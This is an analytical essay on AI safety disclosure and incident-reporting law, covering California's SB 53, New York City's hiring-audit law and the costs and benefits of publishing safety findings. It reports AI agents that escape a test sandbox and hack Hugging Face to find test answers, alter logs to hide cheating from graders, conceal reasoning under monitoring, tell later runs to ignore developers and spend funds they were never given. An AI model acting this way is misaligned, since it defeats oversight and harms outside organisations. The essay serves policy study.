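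Anthropic had argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. In February 2026 it openly dropped its own commitment to pause. The law probably wasn't the main reason. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky's account suggests that a strict promise can also distort the tests it depends on, much as the duty to publish bad results discouraged testing in the economic models.

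Gallagher argues that an audit wouldn't solve this, because Anthropic designed its legal framework to be easy to pass. The article's preferred model is financial accounting, in which a nonprofit board overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards, so companies don't write the rules they are audited against. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended SB 53's open-ended approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. Ball was an adviser on the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues and has since joined OpenAI, but his point has some force, since a test that was demanding in 2025 may be trivial for a model in 2026. An expert board could revise its standards more quickly than a legislature, but it could also come to depend on the companies for its expertise.

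The case for SB 53 is stronger if the aim is to bring the least open companies up to a minimum standard. Lawfare made this argument about xAI, and the company published a fuller framework as the deadlines approached. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the framework did not link breaching a threshold to any decision about release.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

A disclosure law can also fail because companies publish nothing. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers certain software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year. The employer must also post the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the software favours each group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, women have an impact ratio of 0.75 (30 ÷ 40). Under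 a common rule of thumb, any ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for these documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or less than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. As in Dye's model, silence was ambiguous, because the other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the legal definition.

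The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints. The comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), adds that officials had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. An agency that relies on disclosures to find violators will tend to miss the companies that disclose least. The city has promised to adopt most of the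 comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The reports that employers did post also had weaknesses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may also exclude certain periods from the data if it discloses this. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports concluded that job seekers, whom the law was meant to help, can't be expected to find or use these documents.

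Frontier developers can't escape notice as easily, because so few companies qualify that a missing framework would be obvious. A missing test result is much harder to notice, and the comptroller's audit is a warning that two teams can examine the same companies under the same law and reach very different conclusions, depending on how thoroughly they look.

### How thin documents expose contradictions

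Even a weak framework gives outsiders a dated public text to compare with later events. In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, critics compared the incident with OpenAI's published definition of a Critical cybersecurity risk. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models had met it. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's specific questions on this point. Six weeks later it gave Astra the Critical rating, which doesn't prove that the critics were right about the earlier models or that they influenced the decision. Without a published definition, though, they could have made only a general complaint that the models were dangerous.

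Politicians can use the documents in the same way. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quoted OpenAI's disclosure that Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored. OpenAI's legal framework places a model in tier 2 for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its reasoning. A reader needs both documents to ask whether Astra belongs in tier 2 and why OpenAI published no answer.

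This defence works best when a company publishes several documents for different purposes, because it is hard to keep them all consistent. It works less well against a company that publishes very little. It also depends on someone reading the documents, and in SB 53's first year a small nonprofit and a few journalists did most of the publicly visible checking.

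## The 2026 incidents as a test of incident reporting

California had required AI developers to report serious incidents for just over six months when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.) State officials later concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion. The public found out because both companies chose to publish what had happened.

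### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July to look for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack.

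Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It stopped the attack, reported it to the FBI and published an account on 16 July, before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's network. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

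| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not the source |
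| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes the earlier warnings | The public |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That fits the alert of 19 July, but OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to confirm what its agents had done. OpenAI did not mention the warnings from May, June and early July in the statement. The public learned of these warnings five weeks later, when OpenAI conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

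OpenAI also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behavior. Their review covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the first warnings in May. Mission Local reports that the groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the failures. Their report is therefore better evidence about the agents' behavior than about OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

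The warnings would complicate any deadline that runs from the discovery of an incident. In May, OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages, but the company wrote that its incident-response leaders still did not understand the significance of this in early July. A developer could argue that the deadline starts when such leaders understand the incident, while a regulator could argue that it starts at the first alert.

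### California's definition, branch by branch

In SB 53, the California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of four kinds of event.

| Kind of event | How it applies to the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No known injury, and no report of stolen weights |
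| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The right kind of conduct, but far too little known harm |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | A clear loss of control, but no known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, under certain conditions | Open to dispute |

The agents' conduct matched two of the types of conduct that the act lists under catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. But no reported harm came near the act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

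Deception is the only category that doesn't require anyone to suffer harm. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. It said that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw, and that it had little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. The act refers to a model that "uses deceptive techniques" to subvert monitoring, so a failed attempt might still count.

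The act excludes deception of the developer only when it occurs during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. The test, ExploitGym, was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, and KQED itself observed that the models were told to hack, but not "to leave the building".

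OpenAI's best defence is probably the last condition, that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hiding a cheated test score doesn't obviously make a mass-casualty attack more likely. Agents that evade their developer's controls and break into another company might make one more likely, especially if they can do the same to a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI reported that its models' tendency to compromise systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is reassuring about the product customers use, but less so about the company's internal experiments, which the act also covers.

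At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, the state's emergency office, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Neither statement addressed the deception branch. Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI published its findings about the altered logs, so the office may not have known about them. Snow's conclusion is easy to defend under the three branches that require harm, but much less certain under the deception branch.

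Legislators had deliberately narrowed the definition. In July 2025, a California State Senate press release from the bill's author listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents developers would have to report. Amendments then reduced some categories "to those that actually result in harm", according to a later analysis by the California Legislature. The San Francisco Public Press summed up the result as "no harm, no need to report". The hack would have fitted the description in the press release.

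### How other definitions would have treated it

The New York and Illinois acts use much the same categories, so they probably would also have excluded the intrusion had they been in force. Their shorter deadline applies only to events that qualify. New York's office might be able to use its rule-making power to explain when deception demonstrates a greater catastrophic risk. This would help companies and officials apply the condition that is hardest to apply to this case.

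The EU's Code of Practice comes much closer to covering the case because it requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt. Its five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July if OpenAI first learned of its models' involvement on 20 July. But the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules in July, and the AI Act may not cover models during testing.

GPT-5.6 Sol may weaken the argument that testing is exempt. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded complaints from customers who were already using the model by 12 July. If OpenAI had also released it in the EU, the Commission could argue that the company had to report serious incidents involving the model wherever they began. But the internal research model did most of the damage, and that argument wouldn't cover a similar attack by an unreleased model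 alone.

### Published cases and cases admitted to officials

OpenAI had left at least one other episode out of its public statements. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, and reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this case doesn't fit cleanly into the EU Code's categories either.

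*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case under the framework. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. People outside the company often most need a quick warning in these cases, and whether they get one depends largely on whether OpenAI uses its option to issue an early notice.

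By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had occurred in May or June, and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI didn't discover that payment until September, and a short publication deadline can't speed up the disclosure of an incident that the company hasn't yet discovered.

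The Australian government also waited months to learn of a breach. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 would not have helped, because it does not require developers to tell an organisation that a model has entered its systems.

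Other developers had incidents too. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed an intrusion in August, and Google's followed in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In July, KQED had warned that silence from companies including Meta and Google didn't mean they had nothing to report.

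California's investigation of OpenAI produced a much larger number. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents".

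The figures of 80 and 19 may count different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that OpenAI hid 61 incidents. OpenAI's list covers misalignment, which Forlini describes as a model failing to follow instructions or doing something its developer neither authorised nor wanted. The list includes an automated grader that tried to submit fraudulent reports, which is misbehaviour but not necessarily a loss of control. Bonta doesn't define "lost control" in the complaint's introduction or quote OpenAI's wording there.

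The two counts may also group events differently. In one published case, a model added improper instructions to its notes for later work, including directions to ignore its developers. OpenAI found 27 affected sets of notes, so the same behaviour could count as one incident or 27. A looser definition raises the total further. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits refer to reports that several companies were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. Even so, the gap between 19 and 80 is wide enough to suggest that OpenAI had told officials about events it had not described to the public.

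### Investigation as a fallback

Since no incident report was due, state officials turned to their general powers. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions and of staff concerns about safeguards. They also asked it to stop running advanced hacking tests until it could show that it could control them, and demanded that it protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

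A court can punish a company that destroys evidence after receiving a preservation letter, but the letter doesn't make the company hand anything over. Subpoenas, which legally require a company to provide information, came next. Alabama issued one in late August, and California followed at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

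Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" California's investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A subpoena is stronger than a request, but a company can dispute how much it has to produce, and settling the dispute can take months.

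California is suing OpenAI under two older areas of law. The state argues that OpenAI broke the unfair competition law by misleading people about its safeguards, and that its dangerous testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the community. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices. SB 53, the state's AI law, doesn't offer these remedies and instead provides for a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

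Bonta's complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance statutes on its title page but doesn't mention SB 53 there or in the introduction. Prosecutors could still use a violation of SB 53 to support their claim, because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. Two of SB 53's provisions fit the allegations, the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk and the duty to follow a published safety framework. OpenAI's legal framework has a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. If OpenAI ignored its own procedures, it could have broken SB 53 even though the hack itself was not reportable.

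OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and disclosure framework, and said that it had dealt "constructively" with the attorney general's office. Other companies' incidents support his claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't show whether OpenAI continued risky tests after several warnings, as the state alleges. No court has ruled on either account.

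The investigation was a useful fallback because it produced a figure that OpenAI had not published. But it began only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had announced the intrusion themselves. If Hugging Face had missed the attack and OpenAI had kept quiet, attorneys general would have had no obvious reason to send a subpoena.

### Choices in designing a reporting rule

Lawmakers first have to decide whether to require reports of near misses or only of actual harm. The OECD runs a monitor that separates AI "incidents", in which harm has occurred, from "hazards", in which harm could plausibly occur. The OECD classed the deletion of GPT-5.6 users' files as an incident. *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (OECD, 2025) classed OpenAI's warning about future models as a hazard.

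Neither category is a good basis for a reporting law. Lost files are a real harm, but officials may learn little from them about catastrophic risk, and developers shouldn't have to file a report whenever they publish a warning. A better trigger would be an actual safeguard failure that could have caused serious harm in slightly different circumstances. Whether an escaped agent injures anyone depends partly on whose systems it happens to reach, so a rule limited to injuries would exclude many of the events officials could learn most from.

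A lower threshold would bring in more reports, some of them trivial. But if OpenAI's 80 cases are a rough guide to a year's reports from one large developer, a state office could read them all, though it might struggle to read thousands. OpenAI has suggested extending SB 53 to conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not the wiki posts or agents that take over only their own developer's systems.

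Reports could also be public or confidential. Publishing a flaw before it is repaired could help attackers, so OpenAI had a good reason to tell the maker of the compromised software before describing the problem publicly. The date of an incident, the kind of organisation affected and whether the developer has regained control are much less sensitive. A law could require a short public notice with those facts, a detailed confidential report, and a direct warning to anyone whose systems a model had entered.

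California's reporting system could mislead the public. Cal OES must publish its first annual summary of incident reports in 2027, as LAist noted. If developers and officials keep interpreting the law as they do now, that summary could show no critical safety incidents for a year in which models from at least four companies broke into outside systems.

The remaining choice is whether to punish or protect a company that reports. In the suit against OpenAI, Bonta cites the company's admission of more than 80 incidents, which may lead other developers to admit less. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $5 million in legal fees and lost business, while a concealed incident has a 10% chance of being discovered. If discovery costs the same $5 million plus a $1 million fine, concealment costs an expected $600,000. Reporting would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $45 million.

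If confidentiality and protection from penalties cut the cost of reporting to $500,000, the $1 million fine would be enough. Aviation uses a similar bargain for pilots' unintentional mistakes. For AI, the protection could cover prompt and complete reports but not reckless testing or false statements, so a company that ignored repeated warnings couldn't escape responsibility by reporting the result. Confidentiality would still prevent customers from learning which developers had the most incidents.

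### What the known cases can establish

The cases are good evidence that agents can escape a test environment and attack real organisations, and that developers may not notice for weeks. A single well-documented case is enough to show that such attacks are possible. Several companies have now described such cases, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

The 2026 reports are poor evidence of how often such incidents happen. OpenAI found many of its cases by searching old records after the Hugging Face attack, so the cluster in May and June may partly reflect where its staff looked. A company that searches carefully will report more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its models behave better. To compare developers fairly, officials would need to know how many tests each one ran, how it monitored them and what share of the records it checked.

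Unreported cases probably differ from reported ones. Hugging Face had security staff who caught the intruders, and the wiki kept a public edit history. A small organisation with neither might never learn that an AI agent had entered its systems. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't easily check.

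Researchers can roughly estimate how many incidents are missing from a developer's list by comparing it with incidents that outsiders found independently. Suppose a developer has disclosed 20 incidents and outside researchers find 10 on their own, four of which are on the developer's list. The list then seems to contain about 40% of all incidents, which implies a total of about 50. This would work only if the two searches were independent and all incidents were equally easy to find. Outsiders mostly find agents that leave traces on the public internet, so the estimate would be least reliable for incidents that stay inside a company's network.

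## Evidence that safety disclosures can cause harm

More detailed reports of AI incidents would also reach people who might want to repeat them. That danger is easier to judge if we separate the harm a document does from the harm done by the model it describes. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reported that someone had tried to exploit a previously unknown flaw in open-source software. Google thought an AI model had helped write the attack code, partly because the code contained overly explanatory comments and a made-up severity rating. The attempt failed, but even if it had worked, the damage would have been evidence against disclosure only if the attackers had learned something useful from a safety document.

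The question is therefore how much harm publishing adds beyond what attackers would have caused anyway. The best data come from software security, where people have argued for decades about whether to publish flaws.

### Attacks after a software flaw becomes public

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, counted attacks on 14 honeypots (decoy computers with no legitimate users). They tracked 328 flaws over nine short periods between November 2002 and December 2003, and compared changes in attacks on public flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret. Publishing a flaw was associated with 0.74 more attacks per computer per day, and releasing a patch (a software repair) for an already public flaw was associated with 0.48 fewer.

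The figure of 0.74 is uncertain. It is the average of eight comparisons, of which the first three gave effects between about 1.7 and 2.6 and the other five averaged roughly zero. Only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks. Patches were associated with 0.17 more attacks a day in one regression, but with about 31 fewer in another that allowed for the time since publication. The study is therefore better evidence that publication attracts attackers than of how many it attracts. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, which are probably the kind an AI developer has most reason to fear.

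Patches also reveal information about flaws. When a flaw became public with a patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days without one. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the supplier changed, then attack users who haven't installed the update.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared security flaws whose finders published everything at once with those whose finders released information in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more of the potential targets, but it didn't change the total volume of attacks. The effect was larger in periods when many flaws became public, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched security staff.

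### Why finders wait, and why they set a deadline

Publishing a software flaw also puts pressure on the supplier to fix it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. For example, if disclosure raised the daily chance of a patch from 1% to 2.5%, the time taken to patch half of all flaws would fall from 69 days to 28.

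Coordinated disclosure is meant to pressure suppliers to fix flaws without helping attackers exploit them. The finder reports the flaw privately, and the supplier confirms it, writes a patch and distributes it. The finder publishes the details once the patch is out or a deadline passes, commonly 90 days after the report. The wait keeps the flaw from most attackers, and the deadline stops the supplier from stalling. Theoretical work by Arora and Telang similarly concluded that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication is best for society.

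Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made the 90-day deadline well known. It reported that suppliers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. The drop fits the theory, though suppliers may also have improved for other reasons.

### The flood of AI-found flaws

AI has strained this arrangement. The number of software flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). August's total was 10,740 according to Google's figures, more than double the monthly number at the start of the year (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

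So far, exploitation of software flaws hasn't kept pace with their publication. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, written for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws newly known to have been exploited in the first half of the year. That equals 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Flaws found by AI were no more likely to be exploited than others, as attackers had used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

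A low share is only partly reassuring. Attackers may first use a flaw months or years after its publication, so a surge of new flaws lowers the share immediately, while the attacks may follow later. The damage can also grow while the share stays the same, because 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is twice as many as 1.4% of 50,000. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80. Google, which counts far fewer cases, recorded an average of 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. These figures include flaws that attackers found for themselves, so they can't establish how many attacks publication caused.

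Fixing software vulnerabilities is now slower than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the reports it sends to open-source projects under Project Glasswing, its repair programme built around Mythos. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in the ledger by early November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

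Those totals overstate the backlog because most of the findings are candidates that no person has checked. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidates, of which the company had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a more useful figure of 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and that the ledger didn't mark as fixed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Even so, only about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix.

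AI may not clear the backlog quickly either. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two frontier models on repairing six serious flaws and found that they seldom closed every route of attack without breaking something else. The test began in May 2026 and used models that companies have since replaced, so newer ones may do better.

If maintainers can't repair flaws before the deadline, the finder must either publish, which gives attackers working material, or wait, which shows suppliers that the deadline means little. In July, Garrity reported that more than 150 of Anthropic's findings had passed their disclosure deadline without any update to the ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the first update since May came in early September. AI safety reports could create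 the same problem if developers find dangerous abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them.

### Publication disputes in biology

Biologists have no equivalent of the honeypot counts, because deliberate attacks are very rare. Most of the evidence comes from disputes over individual papers.

In 2011 two research groups made a bird flu virus able to spread between mammals in the laboratory. That December the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Supporters of full publication argued that health officials could use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in nature. The board reversed its position in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full that year. One obstacle to the original plan was the lack of a workable way to give the details only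 to scientists who needed them. A regulator that wants confidential AI reports has to build a secure channel for them before the first difficult case.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis et al., 2019) uses this dispute and two others to argue that existing security rules handle dangerous information badly. It recommends judging the hazard before the research starts, considering how much a result would help both well-meaning and malicious people, and choosing a form of release that favours the well-meaning. One of its cases also illustrates a drawback of secrecy. Researchers who thought they had found a new toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no treatment existed. Other scientists later found that an existing treatment worked.

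AI developers now tend to publish the overall results of biological tests but withhold the questions and the models' answers. For example, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported a trial in which people using the model wrote attack plans that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Officials can use that ratio to argue for stronger safeguards, and would-be attackers learn little from it except that the model might help.

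A 1999 memo by the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri is unusually direct evidence that a general warning can draw a malicious reader's attention. He wrote that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about them. The journalist Alan Cullison published the memo in *The Atlantic* in 2004. But al-Qaeda doesn't seem to have produced a usable biological weapon, and public warnings about AI and biology are now so common that one more test score would probably draw little extra attention.

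### What trials with novices measure

Several controlled trials have tested whether AI helps inexperienced people with biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so this result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

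Such trials measure how much a model helps novices, so they don't support either side of the disclosure debate. Both groups could already read anything on the internet, including system cards. Even if AI gave novices a large advantage, publishing that finding wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. A report could also do harm by exposing a weak safeguard, even if the trials found no advantage.

In the trials, weeks of access to a model that answers questions barely helped novices in the laboratory, so a page of summary scores is unlikely to help them more. The trials can't measure whether a report would persuade someone to attempt an attack, or to choose one model over another, because the researchers assign both the task and the tools. A direct test would give two groups the same model and the same harmless tasks, but give a system card to only one group.

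### When defenders can't patch

Software security has a tradition of openness partly because software is fairly easy to repair. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned AI researchers against simply copying that tradition. It argued that the effect of publishing depends on whether attackers would have found the information anyway, how well attackers and defenders can each use it, and whether more people would work on a defence. The effect also depends on whether an effective defence exists and how hard it is to spread. A supplier can often send a patch to millions of computers at little cost. A vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute, and no update can stop people from believing a convincing fake video.

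Suppose a few attackers find an unpublished weakness themselves and carry out two attacks a month until it is fixed six months later, for a total of 12. If publishing the weakness raises the rate to ten a month but gets it fixed in one month, there are ten attacks, so publishing is slightly safer. If the fix takes three months even under public pressure, publishing leads to 30 attacks. If no fix is possible, the extra attacks continue until attackers lose interest.

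Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research papers, which usually contain methods that others can reuse. The reports that AI laws require contain far fewer such methods, so their argument leads to different answers for different parts of a report.

**A capability score** does not explain how to carry out an attack. Attackers may use it to choose a model, but they can also try the released models or read the company's advertising. Hospitals and software maintainers can use the score as a warning that attacks may become easier. On balance, this favours publishing scores, with more caution about detailed breakdowns of what a model can do in biology, where defences are slow. Separately, publishing a score for an unreleased model may make the model a target for theft or help rivals.

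**A failed safeguard**, such as a wording that gets a model to answer questions it should refuse, is the closest equivalent of a software flaw. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can often block the wording quickly, so coordinated disclosure works well. But the same wording may work on competitors' models, so those competitors need a private warning too. If the developer has let people download the model's weights, it can't fix their copies, so a waiting period before publication achieves much less.

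A security measure is different because outsiders have nothing to repair. The public mainly wants to know whether the measure works, and an independent test can show this without disclosing the measure's design. Charnock and colleagues separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations by users or by the model. They think developers can describe alignment practices with little risk, but that specifics about safeguards could expose weaknesses. Details of how a developer monitors its models could help people, or the models themselves, avoid detection.

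An incident report becomes less dangerous with time, because once someone has repaired the flaw behind the incident, a technical account mostly helps other developers avoid the mistake. However, Arora and colleagues' finding about patches suggests that announcing a repair can itself point attackers to systems that haven't received it.

| Item | Reasonable to publish | Better limited to officials and trusted testers |
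|---|---|---|
| Capability score | Overall result and what the testers compared it with | Hazardous test questions and the model's answers |
| Failed safeguard | The kind of failure and, later, the date of repair | The working method, at least until affected developers have repaired it |
| Security measure | Its purpose, who tested it and whether it passed | Its configuration and known gaps |
| Incident report | The date, the kind of victim and whether the danger is over | Unrepaired flaws and raw technical records |

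### No known attack from a required AI report

Nobody has publicly traced any of the major AI incidents of 2026 to a document that a disclosure law required. In the Hugging Face intrusion and similar cases at other companies, AI agents did the damage during tests their own developers had set up.

The lack of a known case of harm is weak evidence that the reports are safe. It rests on prominent cases, not a systematic search, and California's law has been in force for less than a year. An attacker who learned something from a system card would have no reason to admit it. But the companies and officials who want to withhold information can't yet cite a case of harm, so they argue from analogy and from what each item contains. That is enough to justify withholding a working attack method, but it is a poor reason to withhold the date of an incident or an overall test result.

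### What secrecy can hide

Secrecy also harms people, because a company can use it to hide a problem it should have fixed. Software suppliers repaired flaws faster after publication, which suggests that some could have acted sooner. They also had a motive to stay silent. Arora and colleagues cite evidence that software companies lose market value when someone discloses a flaw in their products.

AI developers have left out facts that would have been of little use to an attacker. For example, OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face intrusion didn't mention the existence or dates of early warnings, and these facts would have changed how readers judged the company. Bommasani and colleagues describe the industry as having "systemic opacity" in key areas and recommend legal protection for outside evaluators.

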